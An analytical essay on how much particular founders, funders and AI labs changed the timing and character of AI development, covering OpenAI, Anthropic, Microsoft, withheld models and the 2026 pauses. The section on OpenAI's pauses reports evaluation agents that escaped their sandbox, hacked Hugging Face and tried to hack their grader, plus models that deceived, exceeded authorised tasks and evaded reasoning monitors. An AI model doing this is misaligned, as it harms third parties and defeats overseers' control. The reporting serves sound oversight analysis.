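Catch-up times apply to labs that are already competing, while founders and funders decide whether there will be another competitor. OpenAI's founders started the lab partly because they believed AI was coming regardless. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that OpenAI published or that emerged from Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

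Altman claimed a character effect, in which the same technology would arrive but in better hands. In his email, he didn't consider whether a new competitor would make it arrive sooner. He did doubt that OpenAI could compete. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead.

In its first years OpenAI mainly moved researchers from one lab to another. It hired Ilya Sutskever from Google and competed with Facebook and DeepMind for others. One member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus stock. Without OpenAI, most of these people would presumably have done similar research for a richer employer. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and Sutskever estimated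 that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. Founding OpenAI may therefore have slowed progress slightly at first, by drawing good researchers away from the computers they needed.

Google also benefited from OpenAI's published research. Sutskever reported that month that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm in its work on simulated bodies that run and jump. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any published advance and apply it at a larger scale. The case that OpenAI brought advanced AI forward rests mostly on its later, much better-funded work.

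### Musk's early money

In November 2015 Musk urged the founders to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI received far less. It said that Musk gave less than $45 million while it was a nonprofit and that other donors gave over $90 million (Fortune, 2024), which puts his share below a third. His promise may have mattered more than his donations, since a guarantee against running out of money helps a lab recruit even if the guarantee is never used.

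Musk testified in 2026 that he had come up with the idea, recruited the key people and provided all of the initial funding, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Altman proposed the project in the email of May 2015, which casts doubt on the first claim. The claim about recruitment has better support. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Two years later, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the nonprofit had succeeded because both Musk and Altman were in it, although they were trying to keep Musk involved at the time.

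Musk's departure tested whether OpenAI could do without him. By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers, and Musk wanted a majority of its shares and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman objected that he could become a dictator if the company succeeded in building AGI, and the talks collapsed. According to Altman's testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk then ended his quarterly donations of $5 million, and Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

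Other donors could replace Musk's money by 2018, but that doesn't mean anyone could have replaced him in 2015, when he was famous and Altman, as he admitted in court, had had only modest success in building a company. The quarrel also changed who controlled the technology. If Sutskever and Brockman had accepted Musk's terms, much of the same research might have gone ahead in a company he ran.

The trial produced a great deal of testimony about who had made OpenAI possible, but no finding on that question. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

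### A grant with a board seat attached

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Holden Karnofsky took the seat. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he told Patel that part of the aim was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself, but thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents.

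OpenAI had been running for more than a year when it received the grant, so its existence can't have depended on the money. Moskovitz believes OpenAI would probably have raised its next round sooner without the grant, or got more from its other donors. He hopes taking part slowed AI down and doubts it sped anything up.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the $30 million meant little to OpenAI, then what OpenAI gained from the deal was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. The sum was small compared with the $1 billion OpenAI had been promised, but it was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised as a nonprofit.

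More money also lets a lab run more experiments. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a result impressive enough to attract a large investor. The chance of at least one such result is 65% with $105 million and 74% with $135 million. On these invented figures, the $30 million grant added nine percentage points to OpenAI's chance of reaching the next stage. If OpenAI could have raised the same amount elsewhere, the grant made no difference to that chance.

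The effect of the board seat is hard to see from outside. A message from September 2017 suggests that Karnofsky tried to use money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the other founders, had heard from Altman that "Holden" disliked the plan to create a for-profit company and might give considerably more if OpenAI didn't go through with it. Altman mentioned $100 million. OpenAI created its for-profit arm anyway in 2019, with a cap on investors' returns.

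Karnofsky later left the board and supported Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, as his successor. Court filings examined by GeekWire show that Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on social media. A year later she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Many employees threatened to resign, and over a weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire them, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman returned within five days. The directors could dismiss him, but they couldn't stop him and his staff from continuing the same work at Microsoft.

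### Microsoft's billion dollars

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had supported a lab that no one else was willing to fund.

Other companies had certainly been willing to supply OpenAI with computing. In 2016 OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million, and Microsoft won the business with its own offer. In 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for computing he valued at about $300 million at list prices, according to Windows Central. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI bought what it needed for the project from Google, the company it had been founded to beat. By March 2018, Zilis reported, four or five large companies were interested in investing.

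Interest didn't turn into money on the same scale. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million in late 2018. Microsoft's $1 billion then made up 85% of the capital in the for-profit arm, which implies everyone else had put in about $176 million. That partly supports Nadella's account, but OpenAI had less reason to keep looking once Microsoft had agreed to invest, so we can't tell whether a longer search would have found another large backer.

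Within six months Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, according to GeekWire. Compute was the main obstacle for labs that wanted to match GPT-3, so whoever supplied it had a real influence on timing. DeepMind trained its own larger model about seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Microsoft's money brought this capability forward by seven months at most if DeepMind was already working toward such a model, but the gain could have been much longer if GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to try.

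Some of the billion also paid for work that Microsoft would otherwise have done itself. Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own AI. Scott warned the board in a memo that doing so would be "time-consuming and risky", and Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, so it took scarce computing away from its own AI teams. OpenAI probably used those machines better than Microsoft would have, but the field's total resources grew by less than a billion dollars.

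In return, Microsoft received exclusive rights to host OpenAI's computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an effective veto over major decisions. A Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. Microsoft influenced OpenAI's character partly through the prospect of more money. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 the goal cited most often inside the company was $100 million of revenue, because Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next investment depended on it.

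### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users. The company had already been selling access to closely related models for months, and Altman described the launch as a "research preview" of existing technology.

Several rivals had chatbots too. Google had announced one called LaMDA in May 2021 and let small numbers of people try a limited version in 2022. Meta put its BlenderBot 3 online that August. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had left Google and co-founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September. Anthropic had an early version of Claude but had not released it.

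Google reacted quickly. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022, and it opened its Bard chatbot to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Stanford University's *AI Index* put private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, at $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure, although private investment in AI as a whole fell. Nvidia's quarterly sales of data-centre chips more than doubled, from $4.3 billion in the three months to April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next three.

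These figures are the main evidence that ChatGPT sped up the field. More money for chips and researchers should make later capabilities arrive sooner, and the increase began soon after the launch. But ChatGPT did not cause all of it. Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but Nadella was already discussing an investment of that size in an email of April 2022, before ChatGPT launched. If Stanford's total includes that deal, removing it still leaves an increase of about five times.

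The same rivals also provide evidence that a similar release was close. Google could not have built a competitive language model from nothing and turned it into a public product in 111 days, so it must already have had most of what it needed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022 and would probably have released it in some form during 2023 even without launching ChatGPT.

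A company able to release such a chatbot might not have been willing to, though. Google had kept LaMDA from general release for 18 months and might have waited longer without pressure from ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT launched, even the people closest to the technology didn't treat the launch as a turning point. In this respect it resembles the discoveries Clancy thought others most easily miss, whose importance becomes clear only later. Still, so many companies were working on chatbots that a comparable success within about a year seems more likely than not, even without ChatGPT.

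Even a year's delay in the investment boom would have delayed advanced AI by less than a year. Suppose the boom made progress *k* times as fast, and that without ChatGPT it would have begun *m* months later. Any capability that arrived after the boom would then have come later by

*m*(1 − 1/*k*)

months. If the boom doubled the speed of progress and would have started six months later, the delay is three months. If it tripled the speed and would have started a year later, the delay is eight months. Nobody has measured either number, and the formula assumes that a later boom would have been just as large. But it shows why an event can transform a company's fortunes and an industry's spending while moving the arrival of advanced AI by only a few months.

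### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, had funded DeepMind early and sat on its board. When he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to found a company, Tallinn contacted him immediately, and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He explained his approach in a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

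Such a strategy makes sense only if others are willing to invest. If nobody else is, the investor displaces no other money and helps to create a lab that would not otherwise exist. Tallinn is confident that plenty of other money was available. He has since argued that Anthropic's founders could have set up the company just as easily without him and would have raised as much, perhaps at a better valuation. He says they preferred investors who shared their concerns because they didn't want venture capitalists' demand for profit to shape their early strategy. He thinks that having such investors may have helped with the first hires, but he isn't sure.

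Tallinn didn't take a board seat, but argued for giving one to someone who shared his worries, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The investment also gave Tallinn a stake whose proceeds he could spend on AI safety. By 2023 he doubted that this had been enough. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he concluded that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such work.

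When he invested, Tallinn himself worried that founding Anthropic was "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He also accepts a subtler criticism. Other safety-minded funders, including Moskovitz, reasoned much as he did. If their decisions tend to go the same way, the relevant alternative is a world in which all of them declined, rather than one in which Tallinn alone declined and somebody else filled the gap. Anthropic would then have lost both their money and the reassurance that their support gave to recruits. Venture capitalists could have replaced the money more easily than the reassurance.

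### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders claim more influence than their investors do. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Making its own models safe would not be enough, because rivals' models would be as dangerous as before. Anthropic also has to change what rivals do, through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top".

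Amodei describes three ways Anthropic can influence the wider AI industry. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help society oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff, which gives other companies a reason to adopt the same practices. When a recruit accepts a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

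This mechanism is plausible, and it fits the safety policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote after Anthropic wrote its own in 2023. But Amodei does not count the practices that spread or those that rivals ignored. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

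Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can pull others towards better practices with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. A rough calculation shows what has to be true for the strategy to pay off. Suppose acceleration multiplies the risk by 1 + *b*, and better practices across the industry multiply it by 1 − *a*. The total risk falls only if

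*a* > *b* / (1 + *b*)

If faster progress raises the risk by a quarter, better practices have to cut it by more than a fifth.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about both numbers. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully companies build and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not accept that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence. He calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. If he is right, *a* is small however widely Anthropic's practices spread, and the time lost matters more. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. That weakens the case for leading,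 but not necessarily the case for having a frontier lab.

The comparison also depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, helped it move faster, or failed to change it and left later. Amodei's claim holds only if Anthropic has done better than these alternatives would have on average, and nobody can observe any of them.

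A 2023 essay in Time compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go anyway. The analogy shows why it is a mistake to judge a lab only against its most reckless competitor. Being more careful than Bob doesn't help if the extra runner breaks the ice, or if Bob would have walked if nobody else had started running.

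The history of these labs partly supports that objection. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google with the technology. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and others left to start Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Musk, who had warned that AI might kill everyone, founded xAI. Each new lab gave the next founders another competitor to worry about and made it more likely that AI would be built without them. Google and DeepMind were already investing heavily in 2015, so the founders weren't solely responsible for the race. But if they had all refused to start new labs, there would probably have been fewer at the frontier, and those might have moved more slowly.

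Amodei answers that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because its benefits are so great. He does now want leading companies to slow down together. The danger from authoritarian states is a reason for somebody careful to be at the frontier, but a weaker reason for adding another American lab when several already exist.

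### How far to trust the participants

Nearly everyone who has described these events had something to gain from making their own role seem necessary or unnecessary. Musk was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, which he said he would give to charity, and his case was stronger if OpenAI owed its existence to him. Altman had to show that philanthropy could never have paid for OpenAI's computers, and Nadella had to show that Microsoft had taken a risk nobody else would. Tallinn and Moskovitz have been criticized for speeding up AI, so it suits them to believe that others would have funded the labs anyway.

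Founders have an interest in claiming that their labs have a large effect on the character of advanced AI and a small effect on its timing. Altman's 2015 email and Amodei's 2026 essay both lean toward this view. Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

Personal honesty was a central issue at the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the testimony that no leader in AI could easily claim to be morally superior. Musk's lawyer said four of Altman's former colleagues, whom he listed, had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman disagreed with them.

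Documents written at the time are better evidence than testimony given years later, but the people who wrote them often also had something to gain. Scott's warning about the risks of building AI alone was part of a request for a billion dollars. Lawyers and companies also chose which documents to publish. GeekWire notes that the filings it examined were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

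Sincere insiders can also be badly wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August, but they are still a problem. Seven months before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Musk gave it no chance against Google. People who misjudge their own lab's future are unlikely to know what would have happened without the lab.

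Admissions that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei had little to gain from conceding that Anthropic speeds up its rivals when it leads, and Tallinn had little to gain from describing his own investment as proliferation. These admissions are better evidence about timing than either man's belief that his actions made the world safer.

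## What happened when a lab delayed or withheld a model

A lab can delay a model's release, keeping the finished model from the public while it works on the next one, or it can delay development by stopping the work itself. The best-known cases before 2026 were delays of release. When a lab withholds a finished model, its rivals can release a similar one, and there is usually a record of when one of them did.

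### GPT-2 and the first Claude

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. At first it published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November.

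The people closest to replicating GPT-2 were students and recent graduates. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a replica, which turned out to be much weaker than the original. He decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their replica on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. It performed about as well as GPT-2 and used roughly $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Anyone could therefore download a similar model during the last 75 days of OpenAI's delay.

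OpenAI and its partners spent the nine months studying misuse. Researchers at Cornell tested how credible people found the model's text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Machine-written propaganda didn't surge afterwards, so the delay probably prevented little harm. It also didn't noticeably slow OpenAI's research, since the company described GPT-3 less than seven months after the full release.

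Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published a year later, explains that Anthropic didn't want to speed up the field by demonstrating new abilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, while Claude was still unreleased. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, when it thought the model was no longer as far ahead of what people could already use.

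If Anthropic had released Claude in July 2022, it might have set off the boom that ChatGPT started about five months later. If that boom had doubled the speed of progress, later capabilities would have arrived two and a half months sooner. Anthropic's restraint may have prevented this, but a release might not have caused a boom at all, since OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months without causing one. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution, so the method has had a lasting character effect, but Anthropic could have done the same research after releasing Claude.

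### Restricted access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic's rival Google, received access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

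Outside tests supported the claim about the model's ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete all 32 steps of the attack on AISI's simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

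OpenAI was closest behind. It released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) challenges sceptics who took such results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched only an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had a stronger one, and a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it.

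Epoch AI compared both models with the earlier trend on tests that mostly measure how well a model writes exploits (code that turns a flaw into a working attack). It estimated that the partners' version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The best guess is therefore that Anthropic led by about four months, but the intervals overlap.

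Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was probably the first open-weight model to complete the same attack, succeeding once in ten attempts. By then, according to NIST, four publicly available closed models had also done it. Kimi K3 was still much worse than the strongest models at exploiting software flaws. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

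Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. The networks on which AISI found it comparable to Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, were three new ones with stronger defences. When a rival caught up therefore depends on the test and on who could use the rival's model:

| Model | Access | Result | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public, closed | Completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts | 23 at most |
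| Kimi K3 | Public, parameters soon after | Completed it in 1 of 10 attempts | 100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Parameters published | Similar to Mythos 5 on newer networks | 211 |

Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Kimi's parameters came out five months later. The restriction may have delayed followers slightly, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. But the announcement had the opposite effect, because every rival learned from it that such a model was possible.

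Anthropic never stopped developing the models. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released a successor in two forms. According to the personal website mythos.one, Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone but passed high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 dropped some of those safeguards for trusted partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level ability did not yet exist. The American government later ordered a suspension of access to both models, so Anthropic did not choose every interruption. In October Anthropic widened access again, with three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks.

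### What defenders did with the time

By June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Epoch AI, in April 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they disclosed 262% more than the baseline.

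Partners might have found many of these flaws with older models if somebody had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter. Some of what defenders gained therefore came from the $100 million and the publicity, both of which Anthropic could have provided without withholding the model.

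Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that month, which people called "Black October", and a growing effort to patch the internet. Defenders had made progress in the seven months, but they were far from finished when Kimi's parameters came out.

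The two Chinese companies took precautions of their own. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters only after two weeks of safety testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

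Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured how well the model could write exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing its parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the company did this by cutting hacking data. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Moonshot may have weakened one skill and left the model able to carry out long attacks by other means. This substitute for Mythos had some safeguards, but they were weaker than Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos.

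### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further in July 2026 and stopped some of its development by pausing its staff's access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI used those failures to write new ones.

In a more serious incident, a swarm of agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of its test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The incident was one of at least three escapes in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

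Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on its latest models for two weeks. The largest run it had planned was still on hold.

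OpenAI spent the time isolating its research computers from the internet and from one another, and expanding its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The monitors also read the model's written reasoning where it is available, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect what the model is trying to do.

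The safeguards may delay development more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a ten-week training run could take 12 weeks, a delay as long as the whole pause. The actual delay is probably shorter, because running the model is only part of training it, but it recurs with every run.

These measures did not prevent another failure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had announced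 stronger network controls only 33 days before the pause began, so either it hadn't finished installing them or they weren't good enough.

During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new version.

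### Whether OpenAI lost its position

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, but by September Amodei was calling on the whole industry to do so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to some of its partners during the second pause. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5.

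GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in mid-October, so two pauses totalling about 25 days had not visibly weakened OpenAI's position. OpenAI fell behind only when Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, since that model would have been OpenAI's newest at the time. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, and Anthropic might have moved ahead anyway.

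Anyone who wanted a more capable model in September or October could get one from Anthropic or Google, so OpenAI's pauses probably delayed the field as a whole by days or weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

The effect on OpenAI's safeguards is easier to see, but it is uneven. The company now contains its research models better than it did in July, and its alignment tests stopped a release that it had already scheduled. The released models don't show a clear improvement, however. On 28 September AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. (Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on.)

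GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to the company's November announcement. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked it. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The delay led to stronger containment and stricter release rules, but there is less evidence that it led to better-behaved models.

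### What short, voluntary delays can show

These labs all chose when to hold back and for how long, and they would naturally do so when they had the least to lose. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview while remaining ahead in hacking ability and selling other models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists less flattering explanations for the caution of that summer: the labs may have been short of compute, wanted to cut spending before going public, or hoped to shut out competitors. He doesn't claim that any of these is the true reason. But if cost or a shortage of chips played a part, some of the work would have slowed anyway, and concern about safety would deserve less of the credit.

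We also can't learn much from these cases about how rivals react, because they were too short. A training run can take about three months, so whatever Anthropic and Google released in September and October was under way before they knew what OpenAI would do. OpenAI announced the August pause only after it had ended, so competitors couldn't join it or exploit it while it lasted. We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether rivals would slow down too if a lab announced a year-long pause in advance, or would hire its staff and buy its chips.

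None of the labs disappeared, either. OpenAI's earlier research, staff and published models were still there during the pauses, so its 25 days are weak evidence of how much later advanced AI would arrive if OpenAI had never existed.

The withheld models are better evidence on the narrower question of how long one lab can keep an announced capability out of general circulation. Students matched GPT-2 in about six months, and a Chinese company published the parameters of a model comparable to Mythos in about seven. A lab could probably hold back a secret capability for longer, because in both of these cases others knew what to aim for. Others may match the next announced capability sooner if the gap between open-weight and closed models keeps shrinking.

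Amodei dismisses the 2023 proposal for a pause, arguing that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks an extra year or two now, if labs used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. A lab that stopped alone could spend a year studying its own models, but judging by the record so far, its rivals would pass it within months and build the more dangerous systems themselves.

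## How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in 2026

In another dispute in 2026, Anthropic withheld only its permission for the American military to use its models for two purposes, and the military replaced it. The two sides went to court, so the dates and much of the negotiation are public.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its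 other restrictions but kept those two bans.

Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. The Pentagon held that the military should decide, within the law, how to use a tool it has bought.

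On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, a version of the argument that anyone who refuses will simply be replaced. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February, after which he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat is hard to reconcile with his claim about other vendors, since the Pentagon would not need to compel a supplier it could easily replace. Earlier that month, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported an official's admission that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work.

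### Seven months of migration

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A few hours later, Hegseth and Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

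The military couldn't replace Anthropic that evening. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were available in unclassified systems. xAI had recently agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems, but Axios' sources doubted it was a like-for-like replacement.

Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. The Jerusalem Post reported that Maven relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Engineers had to remove these piece by piece, and any new model needed security approval before it could be used with classified data. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

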